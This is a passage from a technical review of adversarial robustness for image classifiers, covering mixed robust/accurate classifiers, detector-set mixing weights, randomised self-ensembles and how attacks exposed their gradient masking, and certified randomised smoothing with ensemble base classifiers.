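| ImageNet | 86.18% | 78.92%, 59.56% | 81.48%, 58.50% |

The mixture does best on CIFAR-100, where it gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy. It closes almost half of the gap in clean accuracy there between the robust network and the accurate one. On the other two datasets it closes a little over a third of the gap, and the trade-off is less favourable. On CIFAR-10, for example, it gains 1.9 points on clean images and loses 1.4 under attack.

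In all three cases, the mixture kept about 98% of the robust network's robust accuracy. This is slightly below the targets of 98.5% and 99%, probably because the search used a sample of images and attacked the robust network before the transformation. Without the transformation, clean and robust accuracy were both lower on every dataset.

RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy, so a mixture normally places below its own robust network. In April 2026, MixedNUTS was sixth on CIFAR-10 and its robust network was fourth. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS was third and its robust network was first. When Bai and colleagues published MixedNUTS in 2024, it was third on CIFAR-10 and second on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The earlier 2023 system, in a version where a third network chooses α for each image, was eighth on CIFAR-10 and sixth on CIFAR-100.

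These systems are best at preserving clean accuracy, which the ranking does not reflect. In *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, Bunzel compared each robust model's clean accuracy with that of the best ordinary classifier for the same dataset. On all three datasets, a mixed classifier lost the least accuracy.

| Dataset | Average loss of clean accuracy | Smallest loss | Model with the smallest loss |
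|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.0 points | 4.3 points | Mixture with α chosen for each image |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.5 points | 10.9 points | Mixture with α chosen for each image |
| ImageNet | 17.9 points | 9.5 points | MixedNUTS |

Bunzel credits the CIFAR-10 result to MixedNUTS, but the figure matches the 2023 system's clean accuracy of 95.23%. MixedNUTS scores only 0.04 points lower, so the mistake makes no practical difference.

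Someone who already runs an accurate classifier would probably care more about the loss compared with that classifier. MixedNUTS loses 3.3 points on CIFAR-10, 8.3 on CIFAR-100 and 4.7 on ImageNet compared with the accurate network it contains. Bunzel argues that a company might accept a loss of two points in exchange for protection but find a model that loses ten unusable. By that standard, the loss from mixing is acceptable on CIFAR-10 and perhaps ImageNet, but not clearly on CIFAR-100.

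Some of the advantage on clean images also comes from training data. The accurate networks learnt from large additional collections of photographs, which help ordinary networks a great deal but have proved harder to exploit in robust training. The ability to use such networks is a strength of the method, but it means that comparing the method with single robust networks does not isolate the effect of averaging.

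### Tests by other researchers

Most of the evidence above comes from the inventors' own attacks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 leading models from RobustBench, including both mixed classifiers. Its attack, PMA, increases the difference between the probability of the strongest wrong class and that of the right class (wrong minus right). PMA was not designed for mixtures, but this difference also decides a mixture's answer.

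MixedNUTS held up well on ImageNet, where its robust accuracy was 58.31% under AutoAttack and 58.22% under a combination of PMA and a second attack. The 2023 system held up less well when Xie and colleagues ran 17 attacks one after another on ten CIFAR-10 models. Its robust accuracy fell from 68.06% under AutoAttack to 67.07%, while none of the other nine models lost more than 0.2 points. This drop is small compared with the collapses of other ensembles under better attacks, but it suggests that AutoAttack is less thorough against this mixture than against single networks. Xie and colleagues did not include MixedNUTS in their CIFAR tests, so its CIFAR figures still need an outside check, preferably with an attack designed for it.

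Their tables also show that a simple attack can greatly overestimate robustness here. Under 100 steps of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, MixedNUTS appeared to have 67.6% robust accuracy on ImageNet, more than nine points above the true figure. For the ten other ImageNet models, the same attack was off by only two to four points. This is probably because an attacker has to push both networks towards the same wrong class, while the cross-entropy loss lowers the probability of the right class without targeting a particular wrong one. If the accurate network predicts "truck", it doesn't help to make the robust network assign similar probabilities to "horse" and "deer".

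Xie and colleagues measured 57.2% accuracy under attack for what appears to be the same robust network that MixedNUTS uses on ImageNet, a point less than for the mixture. Bai and colleagues had instead found the robust network a point ahead. The clean accuracies in the two papers also differ slightly, so the two groups may have prepared the images differently, in a way that hurt the single network more. It is also possible that Xie and colleagues' attacks were still somewhat too weak against the mixture.

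Xie and colleagues also attacked five of the ImageNet models on 10,000 photographs from the web, many of which do not fit ImageNet's classes, and counted how often each model's answer stayed the same. Under AutoAttack, the answer stayed the same on 16.6% of the photographs for MixedNUTS and 16.3% for its robust network alone. The robust network probably has small margins on photographs without a clear class, and neither system has much protection on them.

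### The ceiling and the running cost

In practice, the robust network limits how robust the mixture can be. If an attack makes the robust network wrong by more than the required margin, the mixture is wrong whenever the accurate network is also wrong, and the attacker can nearly always fool the accurate network. In theory, the accurate network could correct the mixture's prediction when the robust network is only barely wrong, but an attacker who can manipulate both networks' outputs will rarely allow this. On CIFAR-100, the mixture therefore misclassifies more than half of attacked images, whatever the mixing weight.

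The limit may be less strict for kinds of attack that the robust network was not trained on. Bai and colleagues report that another group tested their mixed classifier on such attacks and found it more robust than the robust network alone. The accurate network may help here because an unfamiliar attack can affect the two networks differently.

A better robust network raises the limit on the mixture's robust accuracy, and swapping one in only requires rerunning the attack and the search. If a mixture built on the leading CIFAR-10 network kept 98% of that network's robust accuracy, as MixedNUTS did with its own, it would reach about 72%. Its clean accuracy would depend on how confident the new network is when it is wrong.

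Better single networks also reduce the need for mixing. When MixedNUTS appeared, no single robust network came close to its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer by Wu and colleagues now beats MixedNUTS on both clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the transformer's clean accuracy is about half a point lower, but its robust accuracy is more than two points higher. Mixing the transformer with an accurate network might raise clean accuracy further, since ordinary networks reach 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.4% on CIFAR-100.

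The mixture also runs two large networks on every image. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS has 500 million parameters, compared with 267 million for its robust network alone, but it needs only 25% more computation because the accurate network is comparatively quick to run. Computation rises by 39% on CIFAR-100 and doubles on ImageNet, where the two networks are about equally demanding.

As with other ensembles, the fair comparison is with one larger robust network. Bai and colleagues trained a larger TRADES network that matched their mixture in parameters and computation. It was no better than the smaller TRADES network, and the mixture beat both. But they kept the smaller network's training settings, which they say were probably wrong for the larger one. The test therefore does not settle whether a well-trained larger network would beat the mixture, and the results of Wu and colleagues suggest that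 it might. The mixture is most clearly useful to someone who already has both networks, because it then takes a few hours of computation, far less than adversarial training on this scale.

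## Letting a detector set the mixture

A fixed mixture gives the robust network the same weight on every image, even though most images that reach a working system are clean and the accurate network would handle them better. Bai and colleagues therefore developed adaptive smoothing, which replaces the constant α with a function α(x) that a third neural network computes for each image. This "mixing network" is an adversarial-example detector whose output sets the mixture. It should raise α on suspicious images, which gives the robust network more weight, and lower it on clean ones.

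### Which network to trust

Bai and colleagues first tested which network should get the weight under different attacks. They took two ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, and ran 20 steps of PGD against mixtures of the two with many values of α. They then measured how well each network classified the resulting images on its own. The adversarially trained network did better when the attack targeted a mixture with α up to about 0.9967, and the ordinary network did better above that value.

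The switch happens because perturbations made to fool the robust network do little to the ordinary one. It comes surprisingly close to 1. Even when the ordinary network had only 0.33% of the weight, the attack degraded it more than the robust one. Its probabilities probably change so steeply with the pixels that it still contributes much of the gradient.

An ideal mixing network has to detect whether there was an attack and which network it targeted. An attacker could realistically target the robust network alone if that network is public. Suppose the robust network's weight, α, is 0.85. The accurate network gives "horse" a probability of 1, but the attack has made the robust network's probability for "truck" 0.4 higher than for "horse". The lead of "horse" in the mixture is then 0.15 × 1 − 0.85 × 0.4 = −0.19, so the answer is "truck". With α at 0.6, the lead is 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.16 and the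 answer is "horse".

### The ideal α(x) and why it is out of reach

Bai and colleagues proved that a perfect α(x) exists under one main condition, that no image lies within the perturbation budget of two images with different labels. With this α(x), the mixture is right on every image, clean or attacked, that at least one of the two networks classifies correctly.

The proof sets α to 0 wherever the accurate network is right, so the mixture returns that network's answer. Everywhere else it sets α to 1, and the mixture returns the robust network's answer. The mixture is therefore right whenever at least one of the two networks is. The rule for α is unambiguous because the condition on the budget gives every attacked image a single correct label.

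Such a mixture would have at least the accurate network's clean accuracy and the robust network's robust accuracy. With the best networks that Bai and colleagues used on CIFAR-100, those minimums are 91.4% and 42.7%. Its robust accuracy could be higher, since an attacker would need a single image that fools both networks.

However, the rule for α depends on whether the accurate network is right, which nobody can check without the correct label. Computing true-class confidence, which Pang and colleagues tried to estimate, also requires the label. The theorem shows that averaging two networks does not in itself force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It gives no reason to think that a network can learn the right α from the image alone, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that finding one can be hard. They add that a learned α(x) does not have to jump between 0 and 1 as the ideal one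 does, because intermediate values also help.

### Inside the mixing network

The mixing network is based on the detector of Metzen and colleagues, which took features from one layer of one classifier. The mixing network takes features from both base networks at two depths, after the first convolutional layer and after the second of four main blocks. An attacker can sometimes alter an image so that one layer responds as it would to a completely different image, and using two layers is meant to make this harder.

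The combined features pass through a modified ResNet-18 that outputs a single number *t*. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), converts *t* into the weight α, which lies between 0 and 1. For example, *t* = 0 gives an α of 0.5 and *t* = 2 gives 0.88. The calculation is deterministic because Bai and colleagues wanted a system that others could test properly.

Training leaves the two base networks unchanged and adjusts only the mixing network. The loss is

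c₁ · CE + c₂ · BCE + c₃ · CE · BCE

CE is the cross-entropy of the mixture's prediction. BCE is the binary cross-entropy between α and a target, which is 0 or 1 depending on which base network the system should favour for that image.

CE measures how well the system classifies images, but it is not sufficient because it gives a misleading signal on training images. One of the robust networks classified 93.0% of its own training images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack, but only 45.6% of test images. Attacks on the robust network therefore rarely succeed during training, so CE does little to teach the mixing network to switch to the accurate network. BCE does teach it to switch, but treats all images alike, including those that both networks classify correctly, where α hardly matters.

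The best weights in their tests were c₁ = 0, c₂ = 1.5 and c₃ = 0.2, which reduces the loss to BCE · (1.5 + 0.2 · CE). The factor in brackets is 1.52 when the mixture gives the correct class a probability of 90% and 2.42 when it gives 1%, so an error in α counts about 1.6 times as much in the second case. The choice of weights made only a modest difference, with accuracy under PGD ranging from 52.8% to 55.1% across the 12 combinations they tried.

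The training images include clean images and images attacked using the system's own gradients. The training program randomly varies the perturbation budget and the number of steps. It also adds a term of random strength that pushes α down, so the mixing network learns from attacks aimed directly at it.

### Four attackers

Carlini and Wagner had completely defeated the original detector, so the mixing network needed testing against attackers who knew about it. Bai and colleagues used four attacks:

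- **Grey-box PGD** uses the gradients of the two base networks but not those of the mixing network.
- **White-box PGD** uses the gradients of the whole system, so it can also search for changes that shift α.
- **White-box AutoAttack** has the same access but is much stronger.
- **AutoAttack with an α loss** adds a term that explicitly pushes α down.

They trained a separate mixing network against each of the first three attacks and tested each network against all four. To save computation, they used only AutoAttack's two versions of PGD when training against it, leaving out FAB and Square Attack. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

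| Dataset and training attack | Clean | Grey-box PGD | White-box PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with α loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, grey-box PGD | 92.05% | 57.22% | 56.63% | 40.04% | 39.85% |
| CIFAR-10, white-box PGD | 92.07% | 57.25% | 57.09% | 40.02% | 39.70% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 91.51% | 56.30% | 56.29% | 42.78% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, grey-box PGD | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
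| CIFAR-100, white-box PGD | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

On CIFAR-100, a mixing network trained on grey-box PGD kept 40.0% accuracy against that attack, but only 30.6% against white-box PGD, which can use the mixing network's gradients. Training on white-box PGD recovered four of the lost points, while training on AutoAttack, the strongest of the training attacks, recovered more than eight. On CIFAR-10, access to the mixing network's gradients made little difference, but AutoAttack cut accuracy from about 57% to 40%, and training on AutoAttack recovered less than three points.

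The extra α loss changed the results by at most about 0.3 points, and in one case accuracy was slightly higher with it. This is some evidence that α is hard to manipulate further, but white-box AutoAttack already uses the gradients through the mixing network and may lower α whenever that helps. The added term also only pushes α down, while an attacker who has fooled the robust network but not the accurate one would want α to stay high.

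Out of 10,000 images, the CIFAR-100 system trained on AutoAttack classified 1,173 more clean images correctly than its robust network, but 404 fewer attacked ones. The trade-off was much worse on CIFAR-10. The robust network alone scored 84.9% on clean images and 53.1% under AutoAttack, while the mixture scored 6.6 points higher on clean images and 10.3 points lower under AutoAttack.

### Results with stronger base networks

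Bai and colleagues then built three systems from the best available networks. The accurate network was a large ResNet-152, with clean accuracies of 98.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.38% on CIFAR-100. In the 2024 journal version, Bai, Anderson and colleagues list each system alongside its robust network.

| Dataset | Robust network (clean, robust) | Adaptive mixture (clean, robust) | Range of α in the test |
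|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25%, 70.69% | 95.23%, 68.06% | 0.96 to 1 |
| CIFAR-100, newer robust network | 75.22%, 42.67% | 85.21%, 38.72% | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100, older robust network | 69.17%, 36.98% | 80.18%, 35.15% | 0.815 to 0.915 |

The best-known result, in the second row, is 85.21% clean and 38.72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. The mixture closed 62% of the gap in clean accuracy between the two base networks and lost four points of robust accuracy. When Bai and colleagues submitted the paper, the mixture's clean accuracy was ten points higher than that of any other model on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

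Bai and colleagues let the mixing network use the whole range from 0 to 1 during training, so that the attacks could exploit it fully, but confined it to a narrow range in the test. The system in the last row uses the same two base networks as the CIFAR-100 systems in the table of attacks. Its clean accuracy is 0.7 points lower than that of the CIFAR-100 system trained on AutoAttack, and its robust accuracy is 2.2 points higher. The narrow range is a likely reason for these differences, although Bai and colleagues also rescaled the base networks' logits for these final systems.

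All three robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, which issues a warning if Square Attack lowers a model's accuracy by at least 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. It gave no warning here, which is mild evidence that the gradients were not misleading. RobustBench lists no lower figure for either CIFAR-100 system, but perhaps nobody has tried a better attack. For the CIFAR-10 system, Xie and colleagues found an accuracy about one point lower.

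### Comparison with a fixed mixture

The added network is worth having only if it beats a constant α. Bai and colleagues made one direct comparison, on CIFAR-10 with the smaller base networks. They adjusted each system to 90% clean accuracy and attacked it with white-box PGD. The fixed mixture scored 52.6% and the best adaptive one 55.1%, or 55.7% after they rescaled the input to the sigmoid.

A three-point lead under PGD is weak evidence for the adaptive systems, because they were trained on white-box PGD. The table of attacks shows such a system falling from 57.1% under PGD to 40.0% under AutoAttack, while the robust network alone lost only four points. The fixed mixture would do better than the adaptive one under AutoAttack unless it lost almost as much.

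Xie and colleagues' results point to the same problem. For the large CIFAR-10 system, PGD with the cross-entropy loss gave a robust accuracy of 74.96%, almost seven points above the AutoAttack figure. For the other nine CIFAR-10 models they tested, the difference was between two and three points.

MixedNUTS, which keeps α fixed, offers a comparison under stronger attacks. Starting from the same two base networks on CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing gained 10.0 points of clean accuracy and lost 4.0 points of robust accuracy, while MixedNUTS gained 7.9 and lost 0.9. The adaptive system was therefore 2.1 points more accurate on clean images but 3.1 points less accurate under attack. On CIFAR-10 the two have almost the same clean accuracy, but MixedNUTS is 1.7 points more robust. Its slightly better robust base network can account for only about 0.4 points of that difference.

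This does not isolate the effect of a variable α, because MixedNUTS also changes the probabilities being averaged. The two ideas are compatible in principle, and Bai and colleagues say in the MixedNUTS paper that adding a mixing network would improve the results further. For their own transformation, though, they used three parameters instead of another neural network, partly to avoid creating "vulnerable backdoors". On present evidence, reshaping the confidence is the better first step, since it takes a short search instead of training a third network against AutoAttack.

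### The new path for an attacker

To beat a fixed mixture, an attacker has to change the base networks' outputs, but in an adaptive mixture the attacker can also change their weights. Suppose an attack has made the accurate network give "truck" a probability of 1, while the robust network still gives "horse" 0.7 and "truck" 0.1. With α, the robust network's weight, at 0.9, the mixture gives "horse" 0.63 and "truck" 0.19. If the attacker can push α down to 0.5, "horse" gets 0.35 and "truck" 0.55, although the robust network's output has not changed.

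The lemma for fixed mixtures requires the robust network to have a margin of at least (1 − α)/α and does not apply when α is below 0.5. An unrestricted mixing network therefore has no guarantee without a proven limit on how far an attacker can move α.

A floor on α restores the guarantee. If α can never fall below *a*, a margin of (1 − a)/a is enough for every image within the budget, because a higher α requires a smaller margin. The floors in the final systems were 0.96, 0.84 and 0.815, which correspond to margins of 0.04, 0.19 and 0.23. If the robust network is right by more than the required margin under every allowed perturbation, the mixture is right too, even if the attacker fully controls the mixing network. As with a fixed mixture, the proof needs a guaranteed margin for the robust network.

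The floor also removes much of the intended benefit of a variable α. On a clean CIFAR-100 image, the ideal α would often be 0, but the best system cannot go below 0.84. The accurate network can therefore correct the robust network only where the robust network is wrong by a margin of less than 0.19, however strongly the mixing network's output indicates that the image is clean. The same limit applies when an attack has targeted only the robust network. In their final form, these systems are close to fixed mixtures with a small adjustment for each image.

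It is therefore hard to tell how well the detector itself withstands attack. A mixing network that gave every image a weight near the floor would in effect be a fixed mixture, which can have good clean and robust accuracy without detecting anything. Running the same attacks with α held constant at several values within each range would show how much the detector contributes.

### What a detector's mistake costs

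When a detector alone decides whether to accept an image, a missed attack usually leads to a wrong answer, because the ordinary classifier behind it has almost no robustness. In a mixture with a floor on the robust network's weight, α, a missed attack lowers α, but the robust network still has most of the weight. On CIFAR-100, with α at 0.84, the answer remains right whenever the robust network favours the correct class by a margin of more than 0.19.

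False alarms also do less harm. A detector that wrongly rejects 5% of clean images leaves them all unanswered, whereas a mixing network that wrongly raises α on the same images still answers them, roughly as the robust network would. On CIFAR-100 the robust network is right on about 75% of clean images and the mixture on about 85%, so if the affected images are typical, overall clean accuracy falls by about half a percentage point.

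Using a detector to set the mixture also has a smaller possible benefit than using it to reject images. A perfect detector could stop every attack by rejecting the attacked images, but a mixture always has to output a class, so detecting an attack rarely helps when both base networks are wrong.

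## Averaging over random copies of an image

A single network can act as an ensemble by classifying many randomly altered copies of an image and combining the answers. The random changes might remove the effect of a perturbation that an attacker fitted to exact pixel values. They also make the system harder to test, because its output and gradients change every time it runs.

One defence of this kind, "Ensemble everything everywhere", appeared to set records in 2024 but lost most of its measured robustness within months. Another, randomised smoothing, comes with a proof that no attack within a certain distance can change its output.

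### Many resolutions, many layers and one vote

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, took inspiration from the human eye, which constantly makes small movements and so sees an object in many slightly different ways. Their defence turns a 32-by-32 image into four versions, with 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels on each side. It adds noise, shifts each version by up to three pixels, slightly changes the contrast and colour, and scales them all to the same size. The network receives the four versions stacked into one image with 12 colour channels instead of three.

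The defence also takes predictions from many layers of the network, using a small linear classifier trained on each layer's features. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that an attack on the final layer left the predictions from most earlier layers almost unchanged, while attacks on early layers had little effect on late ones. The layers of one network can therefore act as an ensemble.

Averaging the layers' logits would let one badly fooled layer outweigh the rest, so the defence instead uses a voting rule called CrossMax:

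1. For each layer, subtract its highest logit from all its logits, so that its favourite class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, take the median score across the layers, or the third-highest when the layers differ in quality. The class with the highest result wins.

Suppose an attack has fooled the last of three layers, and their horse, deer and truck logits are (4, 2, 1), (3, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 20). The averages are 2.3, 0.7 and 7.3, so averaging gives "truck". The first step of CrossMax turns the logits into (0, −2, −3), (0, −3, −2) and (−20, −20, 0). The second step adds 2 to every deer score. The medians are then 0 for horse, −1 for deer and −2 for truck, so CrossMax gives "horse". Raising the fooled layer's truck logit from 20 to 200 would not change the CrossMax result.

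The strongest version combined three such networks with another round of CrossMax. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that it reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without any adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 result was about five points above the best on the leaderboard. Light adversarial training raised the results to 78% and 51%.

There were already reasons for caution. The CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 images. On CIFAR-100, the results table shows that accuracy had dropped to 37.3% after the second of the two attacks in AutoAttack's version for randomised models. The headline figure is higher, probably because some of the attacked images were classified correctly again in a final check with new random changes.

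The defence was unusually persuasive because of how its adversarial examples looked. An attack on an ordinary network produces what looks like noise, but an attack on this one produced recognisable features of the target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust. Adversarially trained networks often have interpretable gradients too. The images also seemed to rule out gradient masking, since an attack that can turn a blank image into a picture of a cat is evidently getting useful directions from the gradient.

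### How the attack got through

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, trained the defence with its official code and reproduced the high AutoAttack scores, getting 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. They then ran two checks for gradient masking.

They first plotted the loss for small changes to an image in two directions, one of which led to an adversarial example. The surface was covered in spikes, which would trap an attack that climbs the gradient. Most of the spikes vanished when they fixed the random changes, although a large dip remained. In the other check, they retrained the final layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. It should have succeeded in every test, but did so in only 60% of them.

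The standard remedy for randomness is expectation over transformation, or EoT. The attacker runs the defence several times on the same image with different random changes *r*, and follows the average gradient:

(1/n) · Σ ∇L( f(x + δ, r_i), y )

Suppose the gradient for one pixel value averages 1 but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5. If the variation follows a bell curve, one run gives the correct sign 58% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Averaging 25 runs cuts the standard deviation to 1 and gives the correct sign 84% of the time, and averaging 100 runs gives it 98% of the time. Since PGD uses only the sign, averaging makes the gradient reliable enough to use, but it requires running the defence many more times.

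AutoAttack's version for randomised models already uses EoT, so randomness alone cannot explain the inflated scores. The larger problem was CrossMax, which selects a single layer's score for each class, so the gradient carries little information about the other layers. When the attack changes that score, CrossMax may select a different layer's score. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had described this switching as a strength of the method. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing CrossMax with a plain average, attacking that version, and transferring the resulting images to the real defence.

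The table shows robust accuracy on 100 test images as the attack improved.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack on the version without CrossMax, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EoT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Full attack, corrected figures | 11% | 14% |

Avoiding CrossMax lowered accuracy by 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100, and EoT lowered it by another five and three points, respectively. The full attack then ran a few PGD steps on the real defence, with CrossMax restored, and restarted several times. By then the images were so close to fooling the defence that even its poor gradients were good enough.

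The first version of the paper, from November 2024, reported final accuracies of 4% and 1%, which were too low because of a programming error. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) traced the error to the restarts. Each round of the attack stayed within 8/255 of the previous round's output instead of the original image. The perturbation reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and it could grow to 160/255 over the full 20. Tramèr, one of the paper's four authors, publicly called the error "an unfortunate mistake", and the latest version corrects the figures to 11% and 14%. The other results in the table come from the first version, but the error should not have affected them because those attacks did not build on earlier rounds.

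The correction does not change the main conclusion. An accuracy of 11% on CIFAR-10 is about what random guessing would achieve. On CIFAR-100, where guessing would achieve 1%, the defence keeps some robustness, but far less than the 42.7% of the best adversarially trained network on the leaderboard. Fort reports a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence that uses all 54 layers, tested with his own correctly bounded attack. That is less than half the original claim, and another group's attack might lower it.

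Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because they change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images with a short list of possible labels. Most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the model had. Two selected images cannot show how common this is. If Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of about a tenth for CIFAR-10 applies here, such images account for only a small part of the drop.

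The gradients were interpretable, but this did not imply that the network was robust. They show that the network responds to meaningful features when an attacker can make large changes, but a small perturbation can still fool it without forming a recognisable picture.

### Randomised ensembles that mislead AutoAttack

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) set out to show how badly a standard test can fail. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only this front end, using adversarial training with a tiny learning rate for at most one pass through the data. The front end barely changed the image but ruined the gradients. They then built randomised ensembles, which hold three such systems and pick one at random each time they receive an image.

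The table shows the accuracy of small ResNet-18 classifiers on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation size of 8/255. The last column shows accuracy under an adaptive attack that runs the full system but computes gradients as if the front end were absent.

| System | Clean | PGD | Square Attack | PGD ignoring the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 91% | 0% | 1% | – |
| One classifier with a front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
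| Random choice of three classifiers | 92% | 2% | 76% | – |
| Random choice of three with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD but not Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Random selection stops Square Attack, which tries a change and keeps it if the output gets worse. When each query goes to a randomly chosen network, a worse output may be due to the change of network. PGD still works against random selection among plain classifiers, since they share an architecture and an image that fools one usually fools the others. Only the front end and random selection together stop both attacks, although the combination's true robustness is close to zero.

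The best of these ensembles scored 74% on CIFAR-10, 54% on CIFAR-100 and 63% on ImageNet under an extended AutoAttack. The leaderboard's best scores at the time were 71%, 43% and 60%. The ensembles scored 5%, 3% and 0% under the adaptive attack. An ensemble built on networks with mild adversarial training scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10, but its score fell to 18.2% under an attack transferred from those networks without their front ends.

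RobustBench would not have accepted these randomised systems, but researchers often run AutoAttack themselves. When AutoAttack detects randomness, it only prints a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss, and suggests its version for randomised models. That version omits Square Attack, the only component that would have revealed the vulnerability of a single network with a front end.

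AutoAttack does work on some randomised ensembles. Boytsov and colleagues also combined three adversarially trained networks with different architectures and no front ends. Plain PGD overestimated robustness at 64% to 67%, while AutoAttack put it at 29% to 47%. Those lower figures were slightly below the average accuracy of the individual networks under PGD, so choosing between the networks at random gave no visible protection. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) shows a similar gap on ImageNet. In its examples, a standard gradient attack fools neither of two networks, while an attack designed for randomised ensembles fools both within the same budget of 4/255.

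### A vote with a proof

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem of choosing a strong enough attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier *f*, called the base classifier. They add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and ask which class *f* gives most often:

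g(x) = the class *c* with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c

If the most common class has a probability of at least *p*, and *p* is above one half, then no change to the image with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer of the smoothed classifier *g*. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Brightness runs from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, a *p* of 0.90 gives a radius of 0.64, 0.95 gives 0.82 and 0.99 gives 1.16.

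The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced the observed *p*. Suppose *f* gives "horse" on 90% of the noisy copies and an attacker moves the image by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and "horse" loses most if *f* gives that answer on the copies that lie furthest back along the direction of the move. Cohen and colleagues show that this worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the move, the probability of "horse" is

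Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

With σ = 0.5 and a move of length 0.5, this probability is Φ(1.28 − 1), or 61%, so the prediction is still "horse". The probability falls to 50% when the length reaches 0.64, the certified radius. Every other classifier with the same *p* gives "horse" at least as high a probability after a move of the same length.

The theorem assumes nothing about how *f* works, so it holds whether or not *f*'s gradients are useful to an attacker. Even an attacker with all the weights and unlimited time cannot change the answer inside the radius. The bound is the best possible without more information about *f*, because the worst-case classifier changes its answer just beyond the radius.

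Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for its probability, with a 0.1% chance that the limit is wrong. If the limit is not above one half, the system abstains. Certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet on the hardware of the time. Sampling also caps the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit for *p* is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ.

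More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. The base classifier therefore has to train on noisy images, and accuracy on clean images still falls. The table shows ImageNet results at the best noise level Cohen and colleagues found for each radius.

| Certified ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Clean accuracy | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
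| Noise level σ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system labels correctly and certifies to at least the stated radius. An ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change 100 pixel values by about 25 brightness steps each, or 1,000 by about eight.

### Why averaging several networks raises *p*

The certified radius is larger when the base classifier labels noisy copies more consistently. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) used an ensemble as the base classifier. The ensemble averages the logits of *k* networks to give each noisy copy one label, and the smoothing procedure counts these labels as before.

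Consider the gap between the logits of the correct class and its strongest rival. Noise makes this gap vary, and the label is wrong whenever it falls below zero. Averaging several similar networks leaves the mean gap the same but reduces its variance by a factor of

(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

where ζ is the correlation between the networks' variations. If ζ is 1, the networks vary together and averaging does nothing. If it is 0, ten networks reduce the variance to a tenth.

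If the gap follows a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and there is only one serious rival, one network is right on 84% of noisy copies. With ten networks and ζ = 0.5, the variance falls to 0.55 and the standard deviation to 0.74, so *p* rises to 91%. At σ = 0.5, the certified radius grows from 0.50 to 0.67. Three networks would give a radius of 0.61, and the radius could not exceed 0.71 however many networks were added. If the mean gap is negative, averaging makes the ensemble wrong more often.

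Horváth and colleagues tested this on 500 CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-110 networks that differed only in the random seed used for training. The table shows certified accuracy at σ = 0.5.

| Training method | Networks | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 1 | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |
| Noisy images only | 10 | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% |
| Consistent answers under noise | 1 | 48.8% | 36.0% | 22.4% |
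| Consistent answers under noise | 10 | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% |
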